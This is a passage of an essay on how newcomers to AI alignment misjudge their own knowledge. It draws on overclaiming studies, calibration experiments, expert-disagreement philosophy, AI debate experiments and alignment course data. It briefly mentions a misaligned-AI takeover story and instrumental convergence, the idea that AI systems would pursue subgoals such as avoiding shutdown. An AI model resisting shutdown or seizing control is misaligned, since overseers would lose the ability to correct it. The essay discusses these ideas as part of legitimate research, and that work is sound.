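The evidence fits a pattern where people who learn by reading gain less confidence at first, because reading offers no early successes, but stay overconfident for longer, because nothing they read forces them to revise a wrong theory. Oskamp's results count against the smaller initial rise, and Park's interpretation of the confidence curves counts against the longer overconfidence. If confidence depends mostly on how much experience people have had, correction would make little difference to how long overconfidence lasts.

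The engineer did get one kind of feedback, from her discussion group. If they nodded when she called interpretability a dead end, she may have felt surer of it, much as people in the Berkeley study became surer after recent positive feedback. But in that study the feedback depended on whether the answer was right. Her classmates had read the same short texts she had, and could have agreed with her just as readily if she was wrong.

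## What introductory courses and texts do to self-assessment

The course might have shown the engineer the limits of her knowledge, even though her classmates couldn't tell her whether her opinions were right. Two papers from 2025 examined whether introductions do this, and their findings seem at first to conflict. In one, college students finished introductory classes claiming to know things that don't exist. In the other, people who read a short introduction gained confidence roughly in line with what they had learned.

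### Claiming to know invented terms

The first paper is about overclaiming, which means claiming to know things that do not exist. An experimenter mixes a few invented technical terms into a list of real ones and asks people how well they know each. Nobody can know an invented term, so any claim to know one is a mistake. This avoids a problem with the experiments on zippers and helicopters, where it was hard to tell whether the first rating was too high or the second too low.

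Atir and Dunning's *Learning More Than You Can Know* (2025) compared students in an introductory finance class with students in a class on another subject. Over the semester, claimed knowledge of invented finance terms rose by 56% in the finance class and by 8% in the other, according to the publisher's press release, *Students Leave Intro Courses Thinking They Know More Than They Do* (INFORMS, 2025). These increases are relative to the starting level, so if the finance students claimed very little knowledge at first, they may still have claimed little at the end.

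Students might also say they know a term because there is no penalty for doing so. To check for this, Atir and Dunning offered incentives and asked students how confident they were that they could answer questions about the invented terms. The finance class still made students more confident.

A Psychology and Law class produced the same pattern. In a talk published as Dunning and Patton, Dunning says that by the end of the semester, 83% of its students claimed some knowledge of legal-psychological concepts that he and Atir had made up. That was far more than in the comparison class, though "some knowledge" is a modest claim. Two years later, they contacted as many students from both classes as they could, and overclaiming was still higher than it would have been without the class. The students who replied may not have been typical, and some may have taken more psychology in the meantime.

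Students choose their classes, which makes the cause of their overclaiming harder to establish. Someone who signs up for finance may also start reading about money in her spare time, and that could cause her overclaiming. Atir and Dunning therefore ran two experiments that randomly assigned what people learned. Online participants imagined themselves in a consulting job and received a short training on either GPS or an unrelated topic. Those who learned about GPS claimed more knowledge of invented GPS terms than the others did.

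They were also more confident about real GPS material that the training had never covered, even after Atir and Dunning controlled for test scores on that material. This is probably the more important result, because learners rarely meet invented terms outside a laboratory but often meet real ones that their course left out.

### Why an invented term seems familiar

One of the two causes Atir and Dunning offer is that students who learn the basics of a subject begin to feel like experts in it, then rely on that feeling to answer specific questions. A student who isn't sure about a finance term may reason that she knows a fair amount about finance, so she probably knows this too. The shortcut is reasonable, since people who know a lot about finance do know most of its terms. But it fails when nobody taught her the term, or when the term doesn't exist.

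Earlier experiments support this explanation. The Association for Psychological Science's *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge* describes one in which 100 people rated their general knowledge of personal finance and their knowledge of 15 specific terms. Three of the terms were invented: "pre-rated stocks", "fixed-rate deduction" and "annualized credit". The more people thought they knew about finance, the more they claimed to know about the invented terms.

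The link between feeling expert and claiming to know things that don't exist is only a correlation, but Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning also ran experiments in *When knowledge knows no bounds* (2015). When they raised people's opinion of their own geography knowledge, those people claimed more familiarity with nonexistent places. In another experiment, they warned some people that the list contained made-up terms. Those who felt expert still claimed more than others did, so they probably weren't just trying to look good.

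The other cause is that a course gives students a schema, a framework for how the ideas in a subject fit together. A finance student knows that lenders quote interest by the year and that credit is borrowed money, so "annualized credit" seems to mean something. She works out a meaning on the spot and mistakes it for something she already knew. Someone who had never studied finance would have less to build a meaning from and would be more likely to admit that she didn't know the term.

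An introductory course is supposed to provide, in large part, a schema. When a term is real, a student's guesses based on that schema will often be right. Guessing is fine as long as the student knows she is guessing.

Knowing more about a topic seems to reduce overclaiming. In *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?* (2024), Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning combined 17 of their own studies and found that more knowledgeable people overclaimed less, though they call this protection modest. It was strongest among people who felt expert, who are also the most likely to overclaim. An introductory course raises both knowledge and the feeling of expertise, and in the finance and psychology classes the feeling apparently had the larger effect.

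The same paper suggests that thinking harder about a term may not help a beginner. Knowledgeable people judged more automatically whether they knew something, while less knowledgeable people were more likely to deliberate and may have convinced themselves that an invented term was familiar.

Dunning is an author of all these overclaiming papers, so it would be good to see another laboratory repeat the classroom studies.

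### Confidence after a short text on natural selection

In *Confidence and knowledge calibrations after reading an introductory text*, Withall, Mensink and Rapp (2025) had people read a 1,141-word text on natural selection, adapted from a biology textbook. A comparison group read an equally long text about comets. Before and after reading, both groups answered questions about their knowledge of natural selection, including how well they would do on a test and how they compared with other people. Their confidence score was the average of five answers, on a scale up to 100.

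Withall and colleagues first tested whether a warning would keep confidence down. For some readers, the text on natural selection ended with a warning that most non-experts don't have a good grasp of the subject and that the article was only a casual introduction. Their confidence rose by 11.8 points, compared with 13.9 for those who read the text without the warning, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Readers of the comet text hardly changed in their confidence about natural selection.

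The warning may have failed because it came at the end, too late to affect how people read. Or people may not have needed it, since the experiment didn't test whether they were overconfident. Withall and colleagues cite one earlier experiment in which readers lowered their estimates after being asked to monitor their understanding and consider the risk of overconfidence, and another in which warnings about overconfidence made no difference. Still, a course that ends by telling people it was only an introduction shouldn't count on this to make them more modest.

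The second experiment, with 452 people, added a test of 24 multiple-choice questions about how natural selection works in anteaters, bowhead whales, cacti and mosquitoes. Withall and colleagues expected confidence to rise by more than knowledge, partly because of the research on the beginner's bubble. The results were as follows:

| | Read about natural selection | Read about comets |
|---|---|---|
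| Rise in confidence | 11.9 | 1.1 |
| Test score out of 24 | 12.04 | 10.03 |
| Test score as a percentage | 50.2% | 41.8% |
| Bias after reading | +16.6 | +13.7 |

The natural selection readers gained about 11 points more confidence than the comet readers and scored about 8 percentage points higher on the test. The natural selection readers' bias was slightly larger, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The prediction therefore failed, and Withall and colleagues conclude that people judged fairly accurately how much they had learned from the text.

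Even so, the readers were overconfident. After reading, their average confidence was about 67, and they got half the questions right. But the comet readers were overconfident too, so the text on natural selection probably wasn't the main reason. Most people have heard of natural selection and many misunderstand it, so both groups may have started out thinking they knew more than they did.

The exact amount of overconfidence is uncertain because the confidence score mixes several kinds of question, and a person who rates her knowledge at 67 isn't necessarily predicting a test score of 67%. The comparison between the two groups is more reliable because both answered the same questions, but it doesn't rule out a small effect. Among people who took no test before reading, which is how people normally read, the 95% confidence interval for the text's effect ran from about 5 points less overconfidence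 to about 8 points more.

### Taking a test first and learning the score

Half of the people in the second experiment also took the test before they read anything. They ended with a bias of 11.1, compared with 19.0 for those who took it only at the end. Confidence rose by about the same amount in both groups, although Withall and colleagues had expected a hard test to make people more modest. Those who took the early test averaged 11.6 on the final test, compared with 10.5 for the others. Withall and colleagues conclude that the early test improved calibration by increasing knowledge.

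There are reasons to doubt this. A difference of 1.1 questions is less than 5 percentage points, so it accounts for only a little over half of the 8-point difference in bias. The rest must come from lower confidence at the end among the people who took the early test. Since confidence rose equally in both groups, these people must have begun about 3 points less confident, before they had seen any questions. This was presumably due to chance in who ended up in which group.

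The third experiment also makes the benefit of the early test alone look fairly uncertain. All 450 people in it took the test before and after reading. Those who read about comets in between improved by only 0.3 of a question, so taking the test doesn't seem to teach people much by itself. People who took the early test without learning their score ended with a bias of 17.5, much closer to the 19.0 of people in the second experiment who had taken no early test than to 11.1. This comparison is rough, because the two experiments recruited people through different websites.

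Telling people their score had a much clearer effect. Half the people in the third experiment found out how many questions they got right on the first test, as a number and a percentage, and that the average was 10 out of 24.

| | Change in confidence | Bias before reading | Bias after reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned their score | −4.4 | +15.3 | +3.8 |
| Didn't learn their score | +5.0 | +18.4 | +17.5 |

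People who found out their score lost most of their overconfidence. They didn't learn more from the text than the others did, so the improvement came from lower confidence. The improvement didn't depend on which text they read.

This is a large effect for such a low-effort intervention, but part of it may be rather trivial, since someone who has just found out that she got 42% can base her next rating on that number. She may be no better at noticing what she doesn't understand, and Withall and colleagues acknowledge that bias scores can't show whether she is.

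### What the course covered and what it left out

The questions in the two papers mostly covered different material. Withall and colleagues tested the idea their text explained, although readers had to apply it to new species. Atir and Dunning asked about terms that the classes and training had never covered. Someone could judge quite well how much she had learned from a text or course and still become too confident about what it didn't cover.

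Suppose a psychologist gives one course participant two sets of questions, before and after the course. These numbers are invented:

| | Confidence before and after | Correct before and after | Bias before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on what the course covered | 50, then 60 | 40%, then 50% | +10, then +10 |
| Questions on what it left out | 45, then 52 | 35%, then 35% | +10, then +17 |

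The course did not harm her calibration on the first set of questions, but it made her more overconfident on the second. Two psychologists who each asked only one set would therefore reach different conclusions about the course's effect.

Other differences between the papers could matter too. A semester gives students more time to start feeling like experts than reading 1,141 words does, although this can't be the whole explanation, because Atir and Dunning's GPS training was also short. Withall and colleagues used a carefully written text and a subject that most people had already heard of. They note that a different text, such as a blog post that promises to make its readers experts, could have a different effect. The best check would be to ask the same readers both kinds of question about the same text.

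The two results apply to different judgements that someone in the engineer's position makes. She may have a reasonable idea of how much she learned from her readings on debate. But when she calls debate promising, she is judging the whole agenda, including the experiments and objections that the readings left out, and Atir and Dunning's results suggest that her confidence is least reliable for this kind of judgement.

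### An invented agenda in a list of real ones

A psychologist could test for overclaiming in alignment by asking course graduates how well they know debate, interpretability, monitoring, weak-to-strong generalisation (using weaker models to train stronger ones) and "counterfactual oversight anchoring", which is a made-up term. Alignment researchers coin terms quickly, so she would have to check shortly before the study that none of them had started using the made-up one. She would also need a comparison group, such as people who have signed up for the course but not started it.

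Both of Atir and Dunning's causes would affect the engineer. She recognises the first four names, which makes her feel that she knows the field. In another 2025 paper, *When do people claim to know the unknowable?*, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning found that people claim more knowledge of invented concepts when they see them with familiar concepts than with unfamiliar ones. Seeing concepts they knew led people to infer that they knew the topic well, and so must know the invented concepts too.

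She also has a schema that the name fits into. She knows what oversight methods are for, and that a counterfactual describes what would have happened in other circumstances. She might say, "That's the one where you train the model to act as if a better supervisor were watching. I think we covered it the same week as debate. It's a nice idea, but I doubt it scales."

This sounds quite competent, but she got the description from the words in the name, and her memory of covering the agenda is false. She could make the same objection to almost any oversight method, so it shows that she has learned how people in the field argue but not that she knows anything about this agenda.

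She could instead say, "I haven't heard of it, but from the name I'd guess it's about training a model to act as if a better supervisor were watching." She would be making the same guess from the same schema, without overclaiming.

A second invented name, "the Marlow programme", could help show which cause matters more. The name contains no clue to what the agenda involves, so a schema would be little help with it. If graduates claimed to know both invented agendas, feeling like an expert would be the likelier explanation, while the schema would be likelier if they claimed to know only counterfactual oversight anchoring.

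Real terms can cause the same mistake, and it is harder to catch. Suppose the engineer's readings never mentioned obfuscated arguments, and she hears a debate researcher call them a serious problem. He means long arguments in which an honest debater can't find the false step, which can happen even when every sentence is clear. She knows what "obfuscated" means, so she may assume he is talking about debaters who use confusing language, and nod as if she already knew about the problem.

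## Judging between experts who disagree

Suppose an interpretability researcher joins the conversation and tells the engineer that debate is a distraction, and the debate researcher disagrees. The engineer can't repeat their experiments or check their mathematics, so she has to decide which of them to believe. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked whether a layperson can ever make this choice for good reasons, a question known as the novice/two-experts problem.

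Goldman compares the novice to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other. The juror didn't see the crime, but he can find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is. Goldman assumes that the novice has no opinion on the disputed question, or doesn't trust it enough to use it. The engineer does have an opinion, and if she believes the debate researcher because he agrees with her about debate, she is still relying only on her own judgment.

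### Five kinds of evidence about an expert

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice could use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, interests and biases, and track records.

A novice can't verify most of the claims in the experts' arguments. If the debate researcher says that a certain training method stops debaters from exploiting the judge, the engineer has to take his word for it. She can still watch how the researchers respond to each other's objections. If one answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, Goldman thinks this is some evidence that the first one knows more. He puts less weight on quick, smooth replies, because people can rehearse them.

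In alignment, even unanswered objections can mislead newcomers. If an interpretability researcher asks how an honest debater could beat a thousand-step argument with a hidden mistake, the most accurate reply may be that nobody knows yet. A researcher who admits this will seem to lose to one who bluffs.

Credentials help the engineer less. Both researchers have doctorates and published papers, which show that other specialists think they can do research, but not that either has picked the right alignment agenda. Credentials might help her choose either researcher over a confident stranger, but not choose between the two researchers.

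An expert's interests can matter a lot. Goldman cites a comparison of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-funded reports reached unfavourable conclusions, but only 5% of those funded by drug companies did. Some of this gap could have a cause other than bias, for example if companies mostly paid for studies of drugs that already looked good. The engineer's two researchers have similar interests, though, since each has spent years on an agenda and earns a living from it.

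A novice can learn more from people who argue against their own interests. Neel Nanda's doubts about interpretability, which his own team works on, should count for more than the same doubts from someone who works on debate. Goldman also warns of biases that a whole field shares. Researchers who compete with neighbouring fields for money may get used to overstating their evidence to outsiders, and a novice would struggle to notice this.

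Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. Most people can't work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone who is there that day can see whether it happens. If someone's predictions keep turning out right when novices check them, the novices can conclude that she knows something they don't. They can judge a mechanic or a doctor in much the same way.

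Comparing track records doesn't work for the engineer's main question, because nobody has yet built the systems that would show which agenda mattered more. The two researchers may have track records on smaller questions, such as whether a method would still work on the next generation of models. She could check those if they wrote their predictions down.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later paper, is more pessimistic than Goldman. It argues against attempts to solve the problem because they won't reliably give a novice a better justified judgement. This seems close to right for the choice between interpretability and debate. The engineer can learn a little from how the researchers answer each other and from people who argue against their own interests, but credentials don't separate the two sides, and the track record she most needs doesn't exist.

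### Why counting heads misleads

That leaves agreement from other experts, which is harder to use than it looks. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. They were most excited about research on mechanistic interpretability, tests of models' outward behaviour, and governance. Debate isn't on that list, so a head count seems to go against the engineer. But the sample was small, the interviews are now old, and the interviewer warns that the group may not represent the field.

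Even a large majority can be weak evidence. Suppose one expert believes a claim, and the engineer then learns that a second expert believes it too. Goldman shows that what the second opinion adds depends on this ratio:

weight of the second opinion = chance that he agrees with the first expert if the claim is true ÷ chance that he agrees with her if it is false

If he is equally likely to adopt her view whether she is right or wrong, the ratio is 1 and his agreement adds nothing. This is true even if he adopts her view only some of the time, say 40%.

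In an invented example, the engineer starts out 50% sure that debate will keep working on systems more capable than their judges. Each expert has a 60% chance of believing this if it is true and a 40% chance if it is false, so one independent opinion in favor multiplies the odds by 60/40, or 1.5.

| Who believes the claim | Who rejects it | How sure she should be |
|---|---|---|
| One expert | Nobody | 60% |
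| Five experts who judged independently | Nobody | 88% |
| One expert and four who copied her | Nobody | 60% |
| One expert and four who copied her | Two experts who judged independently | 40% |

In the last row, a majority of five to two supports the claim, but the evidence is slightly against it.

Alignment researchers' opinions can overlap even though few of them copy anyone outright. Goldman points out that people in the same field often pick up views from the same third person without influencing each other directly. Five researchers may have had the same supervisor or learned the field from the same reading list. Colleagues at one company hear the same internal arguments every day, and some of them probably joined because they already agreed with its approach. The interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* tried to reduce this problem by asking people to give their inside views, but that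 helps only if people can tell which of their views are inside views. Some of the interviewees thought the field had suffered from too little independent thought.

Coady disputes Goldman's principle in *When experts disagree*. He agrees that counting heads is often a bad idea, but argues that non-independent opinions can sometimes add weight and that Goldman's formal proof relies on an unjustified assumption. Followers' opinions could add weight if they chose their leader carefully. If four capable people looked at a dozen researchers and all decided to trust the same one, their choice is some evidence that she is reliable, even if they now repeat whatever she says.

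The engineer could therefore ask researchers which agenda they prefer and how they came to prefer it. An opinion adds more evidence if the researcher ran a separate experiment, or checked a colleague's reasons for mistakes and could have ended up disagreeing.

### Hearing only one side

A newcomer often hears one expert's case well before the other's, or never hears the other's. She may know she is getting only one side and expect to correct for this. In *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996) tested whether people make that correction.

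Brenner and colleagues gave 137 students short descriptions of six legal disputes. Some students, the "jurors", read the arguments for both sides and voted for one. The others read the background to each case and either one side's arguments or none. Everyone then guessed how many of 20 jurors had voted for the plaintiff, and gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the right number. The researchers repeatedly reminded the students with partial information that the jurors had seen more. The arguments contained no facts beyond those in the background, so a student could often have guessed what the other side would say.

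| What people read | Average guess of votes for the plaintiff | Average width of the range | Average error, as a share of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides | 11.3 | 11.1 | 18% |
| Plaintiff's side only | 12.3 | 10.5 | 22% |
| Defendant's side only | 9.5 | 10.3 | 18% |
| Background only | 10.3 | 10.8 | 21% |

People who read only one side leaned towards it and gave narrower ranges, which means they were more confident. Those who read only the plaintiff's side were less accurate than those who read both, but those who read only the defendant's side were just as accurate. In a later experiment, 203 students watched actors deliver longer arguments on video. Those who heard only one side leaned towards it more strongly than in the earlier experiment and were again more confident, but their slightly lower accuracy could have been due to chance. One-sided evidence reliably biased people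 and made them a little overconfident, but only sometimes made them less accurate.

Brenner and colleagues think that people's confidence depends on how well their information fits together. One side's case is usually consistent, and adding the other side's case introduces contradictions. In another experiment, 60% of the students said that seeing both sides would make them more confident, so most people seem to understand that missing evidence should lower their confidence, but they don't act on it.

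That experiment also tested a remedy. Before guessing the vote, half of the 149 students rated whether the side they hadn't read would have weaker or stronger arguments. The guesses of students who had read opposite sides were 7.1 votes apart without this step and 2.7 votes apart with it. On average, students rated the missing side as only slightly weaker, so they mostly hadn't thought about it until asked, rather than having a low opinion of it.

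The bias was strongest when both sides had good arguments and the jury was closely split, which is probably the usual situation with rival research agendas. These results favour a course that presents rival agendas together. The week on debate could include a short objection by an interpretability researcher, and the week on interpretability could include one by a debate researcher. If that isn't practical, the facilitator could ask participants how strong they expect the other side's case to be before they discuss the case they have read.

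Presenting both sides of a disagreement won't remove all bias, because people still read one side first. Newswise reports two experiments by Carlson and Russo in which 248 students read the evidence in a mock trial, marking which side each piece favoured and which verdict they were leaning towards. The students tended to bend new evidence towards the side they already preferred, as entrepreneurs did when judging a business opportunity, even though they had watched a court video warning against hasty conclusions. A course could at least have half its groups read about debate first and the other half read about interpretability first, so that they don't all lean the same way.

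### Laypeople who judge a debate

Researchers who study debate have also been running experiments on the novice/two-experts problem, since their judges know less than the debaters.

The 76% that the engineer remembers comes from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). Judges answered questions about science fiction stories they couldn't read. Two AI debaters who had the story argued for different answers over three rounds. They could quote the story, and a tool marked which quotations appeared in it. After a debate, AI judges got 76% of the questions right and human judges got 88%. Human judges who saw only the question and the two answers got 60%.

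Khan and colleagues also tested a single AI adviser that argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. People got 78% right with this adviser. Making the AI systems more persuasive made AI judges more accurate with two debaters but less accurate with one adviser. This should worry a newcomer who has heard only a very persuasive advocate.

Khan and colleagues stress that their results apply only where debaters can give the judge verified evidence. Without it, a dishonest debater could invent a story to support the wrong answer. Two newer studies used harder material.

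In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half sceptics, judge claims about the disease. The AI systems had reference sources and cited them. Debate raised accuracy for both groups. With a single adviser, the main danger was that people would abandon a correct answer. People who started out right stayed right only 49% of the time when the adviser argued for the wrong answer. People with mainstream views who stayed wrong also gained about twice as much confidence from one adviser as from a debate. Even after debates, though, people who felt very sure were usually overconfident.

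The most recent study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), used little-known topics in science and technology, such as the safety of mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The debaters had three turns of up to 100 words each and no hidden text to quote from. The study had a total of 507 human judges across five versions of the experiment. Carro and colleagues chose the judges so that about half began with a false general belief about the topic, which is why accuracy started so low.

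| | Before or without a debate | After a debate | After one adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues: unread stories, checked quotations | 60% | 88% | 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues: COVID-19 claims, cited sources | 63% | 70% | 60% |
| Carro and colleagues: unfamiliar science, no checked quotations | 41% | 58% | 49% |

In the two newer studies, the groups with one adviser began at 61% and 51%, so the adviser left them slightly worse off. Debate helped in all three studies, but the judges in the last one ended only a little above the 50% expected from guessing. The studies differ in too many ways to say how much of the decline comes from the lack of checkable evidence. Some effect from that lack would fit with earlier experiments that Carro and colleagues review, in which debate helped judges less reliably when the debaters had no information beyond the judge's own.

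Carro and colleagues also let some of the judges discuss the question in groups of two to four for up to ten minutes after reading the debate, and their accuracy stayed at about 62 or 63%. In a separate analysis, combining people's independent answers by majority vote raised accuracy from 43% before the debate to 62.5% after it. If this applies to a course, participants would do better to write down their verdicts before the discussion than to rely on the discussion to improve them.

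The engineer's question is harder than any in these experiments, where each question had two possible answers and the experimenters knew which was right. Interpretability and debate could both succeed, both fail, or work only in combination. One could also be more likely to work and the other more valuable if it did. No debater can quote evidence about how a method performs on systems that don't exist. The experiments give her reason to think that hearing both researchers would help her understand smaller questions, such as what went wrong in a particular study, but much less reason to think she would then choose the right agenda.

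### When experts' own judgement is reliable

Both experts may lack the answer, though the discussion so far has assumed that one of them has it. Goldman allows for that possibility by distinguishing a field's main questions from questions about the evidence and arguments on them. Someone can know every paper on debate and each leading researcher's view of it, and still be wrong about whether debate will work.

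Daniel Kahneman was known for studying people's errors of judgement, and Gary Klein for studying experts with remarkable intuition, such as fire commanders. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they tried to find out where they disagreed, and ended up agreeing on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition:

- The environment has to be regular enough that the available signs really do indicate what will happen. It needn't be certain. Poker involves luck, but some hands are still better than others.
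- The expert needs long practice with good feedback, so that she can learn what the signs mean.

An expert's confidence isn't one of the conditions, because people can feel equally sure when neither holds. Kahneman and Klein also note that a professional may have skill at some parts of a job and none at others, without knowing which are which.

Judging an experiment meets both conditions fairly well. Experiments on debate go wrong in recurring ways. Khan and colleagues found, for example, that AI judges were biased by the order and length of the arguments, so they ran each debate in both orders and limited the number of words. A researcher who has run many such experiments will probably look for these problems straight away. She also gets feedback, because she can fix a suspected flaw, run the experiment again and see whether the result changes. The feedback isn't perfect, since many experiments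 are never repeated and the models keep changing. Still, if she tells the engineer that a result is probably an artefact of the task's setup, the engineer has good reason to believe her.

Forecasting which agenda will matter meets neither condition. The outcome depends on systems nobody has built, and it isn't clear which features of today's results indicate what will work on them. A researcher may commit to only two or three agendas in a career, and she won't find out what would have happened if she had chosen differently. Success can also mislead her, because an agenda that many people believe in attracts money and talent and produces more papers, which then look like proof that its supporters were right.

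Where experts lack knowledge, they may extrapolate from whatever has worked lately. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, the researcher Daniel Filan recalls that many people once expected the first generally intelligent system to resemble AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. When language models became the exciting breakthrough, people expected it to resemble a language model instead. Filan wondered whether they were making the same mistake again.

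The best-known evidence on this kind of forecasting comes from Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), which draws on tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on political and economic trends for a living. On average, they did only slightly better than chance and worse than simple statistical rules, such as predicting that recent trends would continue. Specialists in a region did no better than experts from other fields who followed the news. Forecasters who explained everything with one big idea did worse than those who drew on many ideas and noticed exceptions.

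Tetlock also tested students who had read only short factual briefings, and they did clearly worse than the experts. Some knowledge evidently helped, even though a specialist's extra knowledge didn't. Someone who has just finished a survey course may be more like these students than like the well-read outsiders.

Alignment may not resemble politics, because research agendas depend partly on technical facts, which specialists may be better able to predict than wars or elections. But Tetlock's experts could find out whether most of their forecasts were right, and alignment researchers may not be able to.

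### How far AI experts disagree

The 17 people interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* disagreed about more than research methods. Seven thought the first human-level AI would be fairly similar to the language models of the time, while four leaned towards something quite different. Seven accepted, to some degree, the standard story in which a misaligned AI takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. The others may not have discussed these questions, so these counts don't give the exact split. The interviewer concluded that the field is more divided than an outsider might think. The range of opinion may be wider still, because nobody was available from MIRI, a historically influential AI safety organisation that several interviewees criticised.

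AI experts disagree about existential risk partly because they haven't all heard the same arguments. Severin Field surveyed 111 of them for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). While 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as avoiding shutdown. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with safety concepts like this one.

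Field suggests that explaining the concepts better would help. This may be right, but the survey can't show that learning about safety makes experts more worried. Experts who find catastrophe implausible have less reason to read about it. Others may have picked up both the vocabulary and the concern from the same colleagues, in which case their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached their views independently. Having heard of a term is also weak evidence of understanding it.

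The survey shows that someone can be an expert in AI without being an expert in AI safety. If the engineer reads that most AI experts hold some view about alignment, she should ask how many of them have studied the subject. Field's questions were about risk in general, so the answers provide little evidence about debate or interpretability.

### Two conclusions from weak feedback

If experts get little feedback on which agendas will matter, a newcomer can more reasonably disagree with them. A beginner who contradicts a chess master about a position is almost certainly wrong. An engineer new to alignment who contradicts an interpretability researcher about which agenda will matter most is much less likely to be wrong, because the researcher's years of work have taught him much less about that question than about his experiments.

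The same fact also means that nobody, including her, has grounds for much confidence. The gap between her and the researcher is small only because his forecasts are poor.

These conclusions are compatible, as another invented example shows. Suppose researchers are right 85% of the time about whether an experiment has a serious flaw, and newcomers are right 60% of the time. Suppose also that researchers are right 55% of the time about which of two agendas will matter more, and newcomers 52%. The engineer would be 25 points more accurate if she deferred to a researcher about the experiment, but only 3 points more accurate if she deferred about the agendas. She would therefore lose little by keeping her own opinion about debate. But if she said she was 90% sure of it, she would be overconfident by 38 points, and a researcher who said the same would be overconfident by 35.

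## What the findings imply for opinions about rival alignment agendas

Those accuracy figures are invented because nobody has measured how often newcomers or researchers are right about agendas. No alignment course appears to have published a comparison of participants' confidence with their test scores. The courses have mostly published graduates' own accounts of what they learned, a few informal checks on their understanding, and some career figures.

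### What courses know about their graduates

In *Thread*, Clifford asked people who had taken AGI Safety Fundamentals, a forerunner of BlueDot's current courses, what they had got out of it. One graduate now knew the vocabulary and the main approaches, felt more confident asking more knowledgeable people questions, and could better tell when prominent people disagreed. Another had found it useful to misuse terms and be corrected, but still had "pretty broad confusions". A third now got more out of reading about AI, but hadn't changed their mind much because the course spent little time on whether AI was an existential risk.

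None of the people who replied claimed to know which agenda would work, so firm verdicts like the engineer's may be less common than feared. But only a handful replied, and someone who had just dismissed interpretability to a friend might not mention it when asked what she had learned.

BlueDot Impact's *Alignment participant user interviews*, which cover a course that began in June 2024, come closest to a test of understanding. Interviewers asked participants to explain reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training language models, about eight weeks after they had studied it. Most gave a correct but slightly vague account. They said that people rate a model's responses, that developers use the ratings to make the model produce more of what people like, and that this can go wrong because people may like answers that flatter them or only look right.

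Few could explain how the ratings change the model. People compare responses to the same prompt, and developers train a second model to predict which ones people will prefer. They then adjust the first model so that the second gives its responses high scores, usually with a penalty for changing the first model too much.

Eight weeks is long enough to forget things, so some participants may once have known these steps. The interviewers also don't seem to have asked people to rate their understanding first, so the vague answers don't show that anyone overestimated it. More direct evidence comes from some participants who said that having to discuss the readings made them realise they understood them less well than they had thought. Everyone interviewed had stayed on the course, since those who dropped out didn't reply to the invitation.

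In *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, Jones (2024) reviewed the same course for BlueDot and was pleased with how well participants had picked up the main techniques. He was less impressed by their research taste, their ability to tell good research ideas from bad ones, which had gone from "poor" to "okay" for most people. He judged this mainly from their projects, and only half the participants submitted one.

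Self-ratings from MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with research mentors, are consistent with this. On average, its scholars in the winter of 2023–24 thought they had gained 1.93 points out of 10 in breadth of knowledge, but only 1.35 in research taste and 1.25 in constructing a theory of change (an account of how a piece of research would reduce the risk from AI). The differences are small and nobody checked the ratings, but scholars reported the least growth in the skill a person most needs for comparing agendas.

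Of the 342 people BlueDot Impact accepted onto its 2022 alignment course, 18 (5%) were working on AI safety when they joined and 123 (36%) were about two years later. These figures don't measure understanding, because a person can get a job in a field and still misjudge its agendas. They also don't isolate the effect of the course, because 85 of the 105 additional people had already said they wanted to work in AI safety. BlueDot thinks the course helped those 85 get there sooner, but it credits the course with the career change itself only for most of the other 20, or at most 6% of the people it accepted.

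ARENA, a five-week programme in London where people learn technical AI safety by writing code, has come closest to asking about calibration. At the end of its January–February 2026 run, it asked 29 participants how accurately they had rated their own knowledge at the start. Roughly equal numbers thought they had rated themselves too high, too low and about right. Of the 26 people it asked in June 2026, most said about right, a sizeable minority said too low, and only two said too high.

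This shows no general overconfidence, but the participants were using one untested rating to judge another. They had also passed a coding test and an interview to get in. They then spent weeks finding out whether their code ran, a kind of correction that people who only read summaries don't get.

The June group's confidence in building one kind of program that learns by trial and error rose from 3.3 to 7.9 out of 10. Their self-rated competence in reinforcement learning as a whole, the field this program belongs to, rose only from 3.0 to 6.0. Participants evidently distinguished between what they had practised and the rest of the subject, which the finance students who claimed to know invented terms had failed to do.

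TARA's *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline* reports on a part-time programme that used ARENA's material and asked participants how confident they were that they could explain it to a newcomer. This is a useful question, but people tend to lower this kind of rating once they have to give the explanation.

Some people who advise newcomers also complain that many fellows on longer research programmes couldn't give a threat model (a step-by-step account of how AI could cause a catastrophe) without appealing to someone's authority. They may well be right, but this is an impression from conversations, and nobody seems to have tested a group of fellows.

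### From shallow reading to inaction

With so little data from the courses themselves, any conclusion about newcomers' opinions has to lean on the psychological experiments. Someone could combine those into an argument that newcomers should ignore their own rankings:

1. Survey reading gives people shallow knowledge of each agenda.
2. They think this knowledge is better than it is.
3. They are therefore too sure of their rankings of the agendas.
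4. They should therefore not act on those rankings.

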